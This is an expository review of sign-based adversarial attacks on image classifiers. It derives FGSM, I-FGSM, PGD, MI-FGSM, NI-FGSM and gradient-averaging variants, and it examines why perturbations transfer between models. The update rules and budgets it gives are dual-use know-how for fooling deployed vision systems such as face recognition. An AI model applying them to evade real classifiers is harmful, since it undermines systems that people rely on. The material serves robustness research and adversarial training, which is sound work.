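# Sign-gradient attacks on image classifiers and the methods proposed to improve them

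## Adversarial perturbations and how they transfer between models

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. The change is usually too slight for a person to notice. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) show a typical case in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision. The network VGG-19 recognises a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misclassifies it after an attack that changes no pixel value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

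Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used the term *adversarial examples* for images altered to fool a network. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. An image altered to fool one network often fooled a second network too, even when the second had a different number of layers or had been trained on a separate set of images. This property, called transferability, means that an attacker who cannot inspect a model may still be able to attack it with images made to fool a different one.

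### The classifier, the loss and two gradients

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each position, or 150,528 numbers in total; "pixel" below means one of these values. The network turns the list into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which researchers treat as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability. An image lies on a decision boundary when its top two classes tie, and an attack on the label is an attempt to push the image across such a boundary.

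The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's output fits a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label. A probability of 0.98 for the correct class gives a loss of about 0.02, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) writes the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's parameters, x is the image and y is the correct label.

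Training and attacking use different gradients of this function. Training holds the images fixed, computes ∇θ J, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attack instead holds the parameters fixed, computes ∇x J, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, takes a similar amount of computation for each. The image gradient has one entry per pixel. The entry's sign shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would increase the loss, and its size measures how strongly the loss responds to a very small change there.

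### The attack as an optimisation problem

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they ran a general-purpose optimiser on each image to approximate it. Much later work turns the problem round: it fixes how large the change may be and seeks the highest loss within that limit. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, state it in this form for any measure of size. With a limit on each pixel, the problem is:

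maximise J(θ, x′, y) over x′, subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and ε the budget. The altered image must also stay a valid image, with every value between 0 and 255. This is the untargeted attack, which is content with any wrong label. A targeted attack picks a wrong label t in advance and minimises J(θ, x′, t) under the same limits, so that the network comes to favour t. The targeted version is generally harder, since the image has to reach one particular region rather than merely leave the one it is in; in their benchmark, Wang and colleagues allow 10 iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. In both versions the loss is a stand-in for what the attacker wants. A rise in loss that leaves the label unchanged counts for nothing.

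The limit on each pixel is an L∞ limit, which restricts the largest change to any one pixel, regardless of how many pixels change. The main alternative, an L2 limit, restricts the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, while an L2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels. For example, an image might have two pixels, both with the value 100, and a limit of 8. Under L∞, the attacker can move to any point in a square where each pixel is between 92 and 108, including (108, 108). Under L2, the attacker must stay within a circle of radius 8 around the starting point, and (108, 108) is about 11.3 away. Raising one pixel by the full 8 means the other can't change, and an even split allows each to rise by about 5.7.

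On a real image, changing all 150,528 values by 8 stays within an L∞ limit of 8 but produces an L2 distance of about 3,100. Because the L∞ limit doesn't restrict how many values change, an attacker has no reason to spare any pixel whose change would help even slightly. Neither limit captures human vision well, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) say in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance perfectly measures what people perceive. Many authors scale pixels from 0 to 1, so budgets in different papers may not be directly comparable. A budget of 16/255 on that scale is the same as 16 here.

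### Access, scores and what attacks are for

In a white-box setting, the attacker has the target model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients directly. In a black-box setting, the attacker has none of this, though some attackers can still query the model and see its probabilities or at least its labels. Transfer attacks, the black-box attacks most relevant here, need no queries. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, with full access to its gradients, and then submits the perturbed image to the target. Guo and colleagues call intermediate cases grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the target's architecture but not its parameters.

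The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For an untargeted attack, the two add up to 100% when measured on the same images.

Measured transfer rates depend on which images are counted. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, perturbations made on one linear classifier produced an error rate of 22.7% on another. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the second classifier already got 21.2% of the clean training images wrong. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem by counting only images that both models classify correctly before perturbation and on which the perturbation fools the surrogate. The resulting rate isolates transfer but doesn't measure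 how often an attack works from start to finish, because it excludes every failure on the surrogate.

Most researchers who design these attacks want to measure robustness. Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to do this. One is to try to prove that no perturbation within some limit will fool the model, which is difficult. The other is to attack the model, but this gives only an upper bound on its robustness, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. For example, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks succeeded on every image.

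The other use of adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues made such images with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. Their ordinary digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of them, while a model of the same kind trained on such images misclassified 17.9%.

### Why perturbations transfer

Perturbations made for one model can fool another, but their success rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations for a network with 200 units in each of its two hidden layers, and a network with 100 units per layer misclassified 20.3% of the perturbed images. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors on that second network, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. On the thousand-image benchmark of Wang and colleagues, an iterated sign attack on the convolutional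 network ResNet-50 fools ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images. The same perturbed images fool VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, 7.5% of the time.

The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task on similar data learn similar functions, and so have similar decision boundaries. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an early version, in which neural networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and training that classifier on different subsets of the data gives similar results. To test this, they took images that fooled a deep network and gave them to two shallow models. When the deep network and a linear softmax classifier both erred, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and an RBF network, which responds to how close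 an image is to a learned centre and is far from linear, the figure was 54.3%. These results fit the hypothesis, though Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that it explains every transferred mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries were. Starting from an MNIST digit, they moved in a fixed direction until one model changed its label, then until the other did, and compared the two distances. For two neural networks, in the direction of an adversarial perturbation, the average L2 distance was 1.64 from the digit to the first boundary and 0.32 from the first boundary to the second. Their perturbations had a length of 5, enough to cross both. The boundaries were also close in random directions and in directions towards digits of another class, which suggests that the similarity is not specific to adversarial examples. The similarity varied with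 the type of network. For two fully connected networks, about 44 mutually perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the numbers were about 15 and 2.

Transfer seems to require that models share the mapping from pixels to labels, but not the weights and internal representations that compute it. One survey, *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), cites a finding that models trained on ImageNet, the standard large photograph collection, do not have similar weights, so similar weights cannot be the general explanation. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a short proof. Let one network compute w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the image and w is a list of weights. Let a second network use the representation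 Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. The matrices cancel, so the two networks compute the same function and any change to the pixels affects both equally. But a change δ made directly to the internal representation shifts the first output by w·δ and the second by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best such attack on the first network shifts the second network's output by only about 3.5% as much on average, and is as likely to shift it in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

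They then trained ten copies of ResNet18 that differed only in their random seed. Pixel perturbations transferred between copies with little or no loss of success, but perturbations to the internal layers mostly did not. This is good evidence for the hypothesis in the easiest case, where the models share an architecture and training data. However, the attacks were allowed large perturbations. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, the smallest budget tested, 0.25, corresponds to about 64 on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

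In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) instead chose targets that hardly resemble the surrogate. These were mostly classical classifiers, such as nearest-neighbour search and decision trees, working on a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in an image. Perturbations made on the neural network VGG16 with a budget of 4 cut the accuracy of these classifiers by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. Under the same attack, the accuracy of the neural network AlexNet fell from 0.90 to about 0.77. The results would extend the hypothesis well beyond neural networks, but the study used one dataset and one surrogate and did not repeat its runs. It also did not compare the perturbations with random noise of equal size, so some of the damage may come from edge summaries being fragile in general.

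Adversarial examples do not always transfer between two vulnerable models, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with an altered dataset. At first, adversarial examples transferred at a rate above 60% between a linear and a quadratic model, both over 98% accurate at telling 3s from 7s. The researchers then changed two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Only the quadratic model could use this difference. Both models remained easy to fool, but perturbations made for one did not work on the other, because the models had come to rely on different features. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports an explanation by Ilyas and colleagues for why transfer does occur, which is that different models tend to learn the same "non-robust" features. These are patterns that help to predict the label in the data but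 that a small perturbation can disturb.

Two further observations are hard to reconcile with the idea of similar boundaries. If boundaries nearly coincided, models should also agree on the wrong label, yet the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures. Transfer rates also often depend on the direction of transfer, which similarity alone would not explain. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, examples made on the ordinary model fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the trained model fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. *Defense That Attacks: How Robust Models Become Better Attackers* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) examined the second effect with 36 convolutional and transformer models and found that robust models make better surrogates.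 Transfer evidently depends on properties of the surrogate other than its resemblance to the target.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, reply that decision boundaries still determine transfer for each image, because a perturbation transfers exactly when the original and altered images lie on opposite sides of some boundary of the target model. This is true by definition, so it does not explain why two models' boundaries should be close. Their experiment is more informative. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digit images on one network, then tested them all on 100 networks with the same design and training data but different starting weights. The share of networks fooled had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points among examples made from the same image, compared with 18 across all the examples.

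So the starting digit mattered far more than the perturbation applied to it. Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker who cannot risk failure, such as someone trying to evade an airport's face recognition, should not rely on transfer. The result is less discouraging than it sounds for anyone trying to build better perturbations, because Katzir and Elovici's method deliberately stopped very close to the surrogate's boundary, where slight differences between models determine whether an attack transfers. An attack that uses its whole budget can go much further past the boundary.

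## The sign step and why attacks use it

The attacker wants to raise the loss J(θ, x′, y) as far as possible while changing no pixel by more than ε. For a deep network, this problem generally has no practical exact solution. Goodfellow and colleagues solved a simpler version that replaces the loss with a linear function. The exact solution to that version depends only on the sign of each pixel's gradient.

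### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Write g for the image gradient ∇x J(θ, x, y) and δ for the perturbation x′ − x. Close to the original image, the loss is approximately

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where n is the number of pixels. The attacker can't change J(θ, x, y), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible. Each pixel appears in only one term of the sum, and the L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The full solution is therefore

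δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

The sum of absolute values in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient. The size of gᵢ determines how much the attacker gains from pixel i, but not how far the pixel should move. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds this δ to the image and needs only one gradient computation. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of J(θ, x, t), where t is the chosen wrong label.

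Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), who argue against the sign in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, use the example of two pixels with the gradient (0.5, 0.1). The sign step is (ε, ε), and its predicted gain is 0.5ε + 0.1ε = 0.6ε. Scaling the gradient until its larger entry reaches the limit would keep its proportions and give the step (ε, 0.2ε), with a predicted gain of 0.5ε + 0.02ε = 0.52ε. The sign step's predicted gain is larger because it moves the second pixel by the full ε, which under an L∞ limit doesn't reduce how far the first can move.

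The gap can be much larger when the gradient is uneven across many pixels. If one pixel has a gradient of 1 and 999 others have a gradient of 0.01, the sign step gains about 11ε and the scaled gradient about 1.1ε. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training with the scaled gradient, but it improved the network's accuracy much less than training with the sign did. They suggested that the network might have been able to resist the scaled-gradient perturbations more easily.

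The steepest direction depends on how the size of a step is measured. Under an L2 limit of ε, the raw gradient gives a better step than its sign. Changing one pixel reduces how far the others can move, so the attacker should make the largest changes where the gradient is largest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best perturbation is ε·g/‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's L2 length. For the gradient (0.5, 0.1), this is about (0.98ε, 0.20ε), with a gain of 0.51ε. The sign step has to shrink to (0.71ε, 0.71ε) to fit the same limit, and it gains only 0.42ε.

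The derivation also shows how a change too small to notice can have a large effect. If the average size of a gradient entry is m, the predicted gain is εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves any further. Suppose an image has 150,528 pixel values, the budget is 4 and the average gradient entry is 0.00001. Each pixel adds only 0.00004 to the loss on average, but together they add about 6. A loss of 3 means the correct label has a probability of only 5%. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every gradient entry had that average size, moving each pixel up or down by 4 at random would typically change the loss by about 0.016.

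For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation within the budget. The loss depends on the image only through a weighted sum of its pixels, and it always rises as that sum moves towards the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after FGSM with a budget of 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

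### The linearity hypothesis

A deep network isn't linear, so the same formula might have failed there. But Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models, an idea called the linearity hypothesis. They pointed out that designers choose components that behave linearly over much of their range, such as the rectified linear unit, because this makes networks easier to train. Researchers had previously speculated that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Many later authors, including Cheng and colleagues, cite the linearity hypothesis as the reason for using the sign.

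The original evidence that the loss is close to linear was partly that FGSM worked. It gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This shows that the gradient pointed in a useful direction, but not that the loss is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues tested linearity more directly by moving one image of a 4 along the sign direction and plotting the logit of each class. The logits followed a few straight segments, and the image stayed misclassified over a wide range of budgets. They also attacked a shallow RBF network, which is strongly nonlinear. It misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a more linear network.

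In later experiments on larger networks, the linear approximation often broke down within the budgets attackers use. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and aimed each image at the class with the lowest predicted probability. A single sign step reduced accuracy to 27.2% with a budget of 4, but only to 29.5% with a budget of 16. If the logits had changed linearly, a correctly classified image that lost its label at the smaller budget could not have regained it at the larger one. When they took many small steps and recomputed the gradient before each, accuracy fell to 5.5% with a budget of 4 and 0.7% with a budget of 16.

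The approximation was even worse for a network adversarially trained on single-step attacks. At a budget of 16, its accuracy was 73.9% against the single-step attack and 1.5% against the repeated one. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) attributes this to the model learning to make its own gradient less informative. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the single-step attack stronger on every model tested, including models without adversarial training. This suggests that the loss is generally less smooth right around the original image, where FGSM computes its gradient.

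In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found adversarial perturbations whose inner product with the gradient was negative. These perturbations fooled the model even though the linear approximation predicts that they would lower the loss. Their perturbations also aligned less with the gradient as they grew larger. For small budgets, though, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as an attack with many steps.

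So the linearity hypothesis describes the loss reasonably well over short distances, but poorly over the whole of a typical perturbation budget. These experiments don't establish whether linearity is the main cause of vulnerability. Many small effects can still add up in a network whose loss is curved, but perturbations that go against the gradient need another explanation.

### Repeating the step: I-FGSM and PGD

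If the gradient is reliable only over short distances, the obvious remedy is to move a short distance and compute it again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method. Most later authors call it I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. It begins with x₀ = x and repeats two lines for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1:

gₜ = ∇x J(θ, xₜ, y)

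xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

The first line computes the gradient at the current image, not at the original one. The second moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction of its sign, then clips the result. For pixel i, clipping replaces a proposed value x′ᵢ with

min{255, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ}}.

With a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at 250 has to stay between 242 and 255, because 258 isn't a valid pixel value.

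Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For a budget of ε = 16, this gives 20 steps, enough for a pixel to reach the limit even if two steps go the wrong way. They chose the rule as a rough compromise between reaching the edge of the budget and limiting computation. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3 at the smallest budget, 2, and accuracy then stayed about level up to a budget of 32. The iterated attack gained more from larger budgets and was stronger than FGSM at budgets below 48.

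Many later papers set α = ε/T instead, so with a budget of 16 and ten steps, each step moves a pixel by 1.6. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that T steps of this size can never exceed the budget, so the attack only has to clip pixels to their valid range. But the attacker has to fix the number of steps in advance, since it determines the step size, and a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. A pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 above its starting value.

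Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard for testing and training robust models. It uses the same two lines as I-FGSM but starts from a random point within the budget:

x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

The "projected" in projected gradient descent (PGD) comes from optimisation, where projection means moving a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ limit, this means clipping each pixel. PGD needs the clipping because a pixel may start near the limit and the step size is no longer tied to the number of steps. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of 2, so a pixel that starts at −8 can reach at most +6. Their hardest test of the trained model used 20 steps of the same size. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget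 of 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 1.

The random start lets an attacker run PGD several times on the same image and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. From this, they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much better perturbations. Their experiments don't rule out rare perturbations with a much higher loss that gradients fail to find.

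A single random start makes little difference. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a seven-step sign attack on a robust CIFAR-10 model. Robust accuracy was 43.2% with a random start and 43.27% when the attack started from the original image. Repeated random starts help the attack more. On Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST model, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 90.4% after 20 runs.

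### Why repeated attacks keep the sign

The derivation of FGSM doesn't fully justify using the sign in I-FGSM or PGD. FGSM takes only one step, which has to fit within the budget ε, and the sign makes the best use of that step. In an iterative attack, ε limits only the total change, and the attacker chooses the step size α. A pixel that moves only slightly in one step can move further in later ones, and a pixel that moves too far gets clipped. An iterative attack could therefore follow the raw gradient and still use the whole budget. The reasons for keeping the sign are largely practical.

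One reason attacks use the sign is that raw image gradients are small and vary greatly in size. With cross-entropy loss, the image gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The weight on the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label, and the weights on the other classes add up to the same amount. When p is 0.98, 1 − p is 0.02. If the attack pushes p down to 0.05, 1 − p rises to 0.95, nearly 50 times as much. A multiplier that suits the raw gradient at the start of an attack may therefore be far too large by the end, and one that suits an uncertain prediction may barely change an image that the network classifies with confidence.

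The scale of the gradient makes a good step size harder to find. Yang and colleagues tried seven values between 0.2ε and 2ε for sign steps, but values from 1 to more than 30,000 for raw-gradient steps, on images with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. If a pixel needs a multiplier of 1,000 to move by 8/255, its gradient is about 0.00003. Taking the sign removes this scale, so an attacker can choose the step size α from the budget and the number of steps without looking at the gradient. Mądry and colleagues said they used the sign because it "makes the choice of the step size simpler".

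The sign also brings pixels to the limit quickly, since a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far at each step as one with a large gradient. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, 86.9% of pixels were at the limit after seven steps with the sign, compared with 59.1% with the raw gradient. The sign attack was slightly stronger and needed far less tuning. Robust accuracy was 43.19% under the sign attack and 44.54% under the raw gradient with a carefully tuned step size.

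In theory, the fixed step size can keep a sign-based attack from converging. Near a maximum of the loss, the gradient shrinks and so does a raw-gradient step, but a sign step stays the same size and can jump back and forth across the maximum. Tao and colleagues cite simple, single-peak problems on which sign-based methods never converge. They also point out that the sign step generally differs in direction from the gradient. An attack only needs to change the label, which it can do without reaching the maximum, so experiments are needed to show how much either problem matters within 10 or 20 steps.

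### Does repeating the step reduce transfer?

More steps usually make an attack stronger on the surrogate, but researchers have long reported that they make the perturbation less likely to fool other models. The claim goes back to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, where Kurakin and colleagues made perturbations on one Inception v3 network with a budget of 16 and tested them on three others. The size of the effect depends on which images they counted.

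| Attack and images counted | Second Inception v3 | Inception v3 with a different activation function | Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, only images that fooled the surrogate | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| I-FGSM, only images that fooled the surrogate | 46% | 45% | 33% |
| FGSM, all images | 52% | 53% | 45% |
| I-FGSM, all images | 51% | 50% | 42% |

FGSM's lead over I-FGSM in transfer is 10 to 14 percentage points among images that fooled the surrogate, but only 1 to 3 points across all images. Part of the difference comes from the selection, because I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on more images (an error rate of 78%, against 65% for FGSM) and the additional ones may be harder to transfer. The smaller gap is the relevant one for an attacker who submits every image.

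The smaller gap still seems to be real. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so a difference of 1 to 3 points could easily be chance, but FGSM led in all 12 pairings of four networks, by up to 10 points. Its lead was larger on a stricter test, which counts an error only when the correct label is missing from the network's top five guesses. On that test, FGSM caused error rates of 22% to 28% on the first surrogate's three targets, compared with 13% to 18% for I-FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that repeated attacks overfit to the surrogate's parameters, but they did not test this.

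Mądry and colleagues got mixed results on targets that they had adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, PGD transferred better than FGSM when the surrogate was a separately trained copy of the robust network: the target's accuracy was 64.2% under PGD and 67.0% under FGSM. When the surrogate was an ordinarily trained copy, the attacks were nearly equal, with accuracies of 86.0% under PGD and 85.6% under FGSM. On MNIST, with a surrogate of a different design, FGSM was better by one point. This pattern would fit the overfitting explanation, since fitting the surrogate closely should do less harm when the target closely resembles it, but the differences are small.

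More recently, *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) confirms the trade-off for plain I-FGSM, reporting that perturbations from FGSM transferred better than those from I-FGSM with four or more steps. It proposes that the directions an attack takes near the original image help transfer more than those further away. But attacks that began with large steps and then shrank them still transferred worse than FGSM or a few steps of I-FGSM, so this doesn't explain all of the loss in transfer.

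Perturbation size may also explain some of the difference in transfer. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, but I-FGSM leaves a pixel short of the limit whenever the sign of its gradient changes between steps, at least when α = ε/T. Two attacks with the same ε can therefore differ considerably in the overall size of their perturbations, and larger perturbations tend to transfer better. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, raising the budget from 8 to 16 increased the number of transferred examples by more than 20%, while the number that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%.

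Repeating the step doesn't reduce transfer in every attack. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested a version of I-FGSM that adds momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later steps, and computes gradients on altered copies of the image. Going from ten steps to 50 increased its success rate on undefended target models by 6.9% on average. The loss of transfer therefore seems specific to the plain method, in which each step depends entirely on the sign of the surrogate's latest gradient.

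## Steadying the gradient before its sign is taken

I-FGSM takes the sign of the latest gradient alone. Many later attacks keep the sign step but first average gradients over earlier steps, nearby images, altered copies of the image or several surrogate models.

### Momentum: MI-FGSM

The best-known of these attacks is MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method of Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running sum m of past gradients, starting from m₀ = 0. With gₜ as the gradient at the current image, each iteration computes

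mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)

where α = ε/T. Dividing by the L1 norm ‖gₜ‖₁ gives every gradient the same total size. In I-FGSM this would change nothing, but in a running sum the later gradients, which are often much larger, would otherwise swamp the earlier ones.

At each step, the decay factor μ multiplies the running sum of past gradients before the new gradient is added. At μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 all past gradients count equally. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that the attack's success rate on other models peaked at around 1.

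This example covers one pixel over three iterations, with a budget of 16, ten planned steps (so α = 1.6) and μ = 1. The pixel's gradient, measured in millionths, is positive, then negative, then positive again.

| Iteration | Pixel's gradient | L1 norm of the whole gradient | Gradient after division | Running sum | MI-FGSM moves the pixel by | I-FGSM would move it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
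| 1 | +20 | 2 | +10 | +10 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| 2 | −240 | 40 | −6 | +4 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| 3 | +150 | 50 | +3 | +7 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

The negative gradient in the second iteration reduces the sum but leaves it positive, so the pixel ends 4.8 above its starting value. With the same gradients, I-FGSM would leave it only 1.6 above. Without the division, the sums would be +20, −220 and −70, and the large second gradient would make the pixel move down in both remaining steps. With μ = 0.5, the sums would be +10, −1 and +2.5, and the pixel would move as in I-FGSM.

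Dong and colleagues made perturbations on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 and ten iterations. MI-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of images, compared with 22.8% for I-FGSM and 28.2% for FGSM, and it fooled Inception v3 itself on every image. As the number of iterations rose from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Three networks trained on perturbations from several models were much harder to fool. MI-FGSM fooled them on 7.8% to 15.2% of images, about twice I-FGSM's rate.

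Dong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that successive MI-FGSM steps agree more closely in direction than successive I-FGSM steps, which they argue helps the attack escape small regions where only the surrogate makes a mistake. The second is that steadier steps also move pixels further, as in the example above, and a larger perturbation may transfer better whatever its direction. Separating these effects would require comparing the attacks at equal perturbation size, but Dong and colleagues matched only the budget.

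Momentum also helps attacks that don't take the sign. In an L2 version that steps along the running sum instead of its sign, with six other networks as surrogates, momentum raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 65.3% to 89.7%. Sign steps still have a convergence problem when momentum is added, and Tao and colleagues designed another momentum attack, AdaMI, to correct it.

### Looking ahead: NI-FGSM

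MI-FGSM computes the gradient at the current image, although the running sum already indicates roughly where the next step will go. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, proposed computing it further along that path. Their attack, NI-FGSM, borrows a method from the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. It first forms a temporary image,

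x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · mₜ,

then computes the gradient at x̃ₜ, adds it to the running sum as in MI-FGSM, and takes the sign step from xₜ. If the accumulated direction is about to overshoot a maximum of the loss, the gradient at the temporary image can already point back.

Taken literally, the formula gives almost no look-ahead. Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 pixel values, and the absolute values of each divided gradient add up to 1, so even after nine steps α · μ · mₜ moves the average pixel value by at most about 0.00005 on the 0-to-255 scale. Dividing each gradient by its average absolute value, instead of the sum, would give a look-ahead of several pixel levels without changing any sign in MI-FGSM. The reported gains for NI-FGSM presumably come from code that uses a scale like this.

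Those gains are modest. In a later comparison in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021), looking ahead raised the rate at which attacks built on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 from 43.6% to 51.7%, with a budget of 16. It changed the rate by less than half a percentage point on three adversarially trained networks. The 43.6% for MI-FGSM is about five points below the figure Dong and colleagues reported for the same two networks and budget, so small differences between papers mean little.

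### Averaging over nearby images

Momentum and look-ahead use gradients only from points on or near the attack's path. Wang and He also sampled the surrounding region, in a method they called variance tuning. At each iteration they add random noise to the current image N times, average the gradients at the noisy images, and subtract the gradient at the image itself:

vₜ = (1/N) · [∇x J(θ, xₜ + r₁, y) + … + ∇x J(θ, xₜ + r_N, y)] − ∇x J(θ, xₜ, y).

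They call vₜ the gradient variance, although it is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. The next iteration adds this correction to its own gradient before dividing by the L1 norm:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + (gₜ + vₜ₋₁) / ‖gₜ + vₜ₋₁‖₁.

If the gradient hardly changes between the two iterations, gₜ nearly cancels the subtracted term, so the correction replaces the gradient at one point with approximately the average over the neighbourhood. Averaging removes features of the loss that exist only at that point. Wang and He used 20 noisy images with noise of up to 1.5 times the budget, so with a budget of 16 each pixel could shift by up to 24.

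Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, objected that a correction from the previous image may not suit the current one. Their attack averages the gradients at 20 noisy copies of the current image and compares that average, ḡ, with the image's own gradient g. If s is the cosine similarity of the two, the attack uses

s · g + (1 − s) · ḡ.

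The image's own gradient gets 90% of the weight when the similarity is 0.9 and 20% when it is 0.2, and the neighbourhood gets the rest. The method then adds the result to the running sum of MI-FGSM.

The gradient relevance attack also shrinks the step for pixels that keep changing direction. It multiplies a pixel's step size by a factor η, between 0 and 1, whenever the sign of that pixel's running sum flips. If η were 0.9, three flips would reduce a step of 1.6 to about 1.17. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that a pixel that moves back and forth is probably near its best value, and that a fixed step prevents it from getting closer. This decay indicator keeps the direction given by the sign but lets different pixels move by different amounts, which makes the attack similar to methods that replace the sign altogether.

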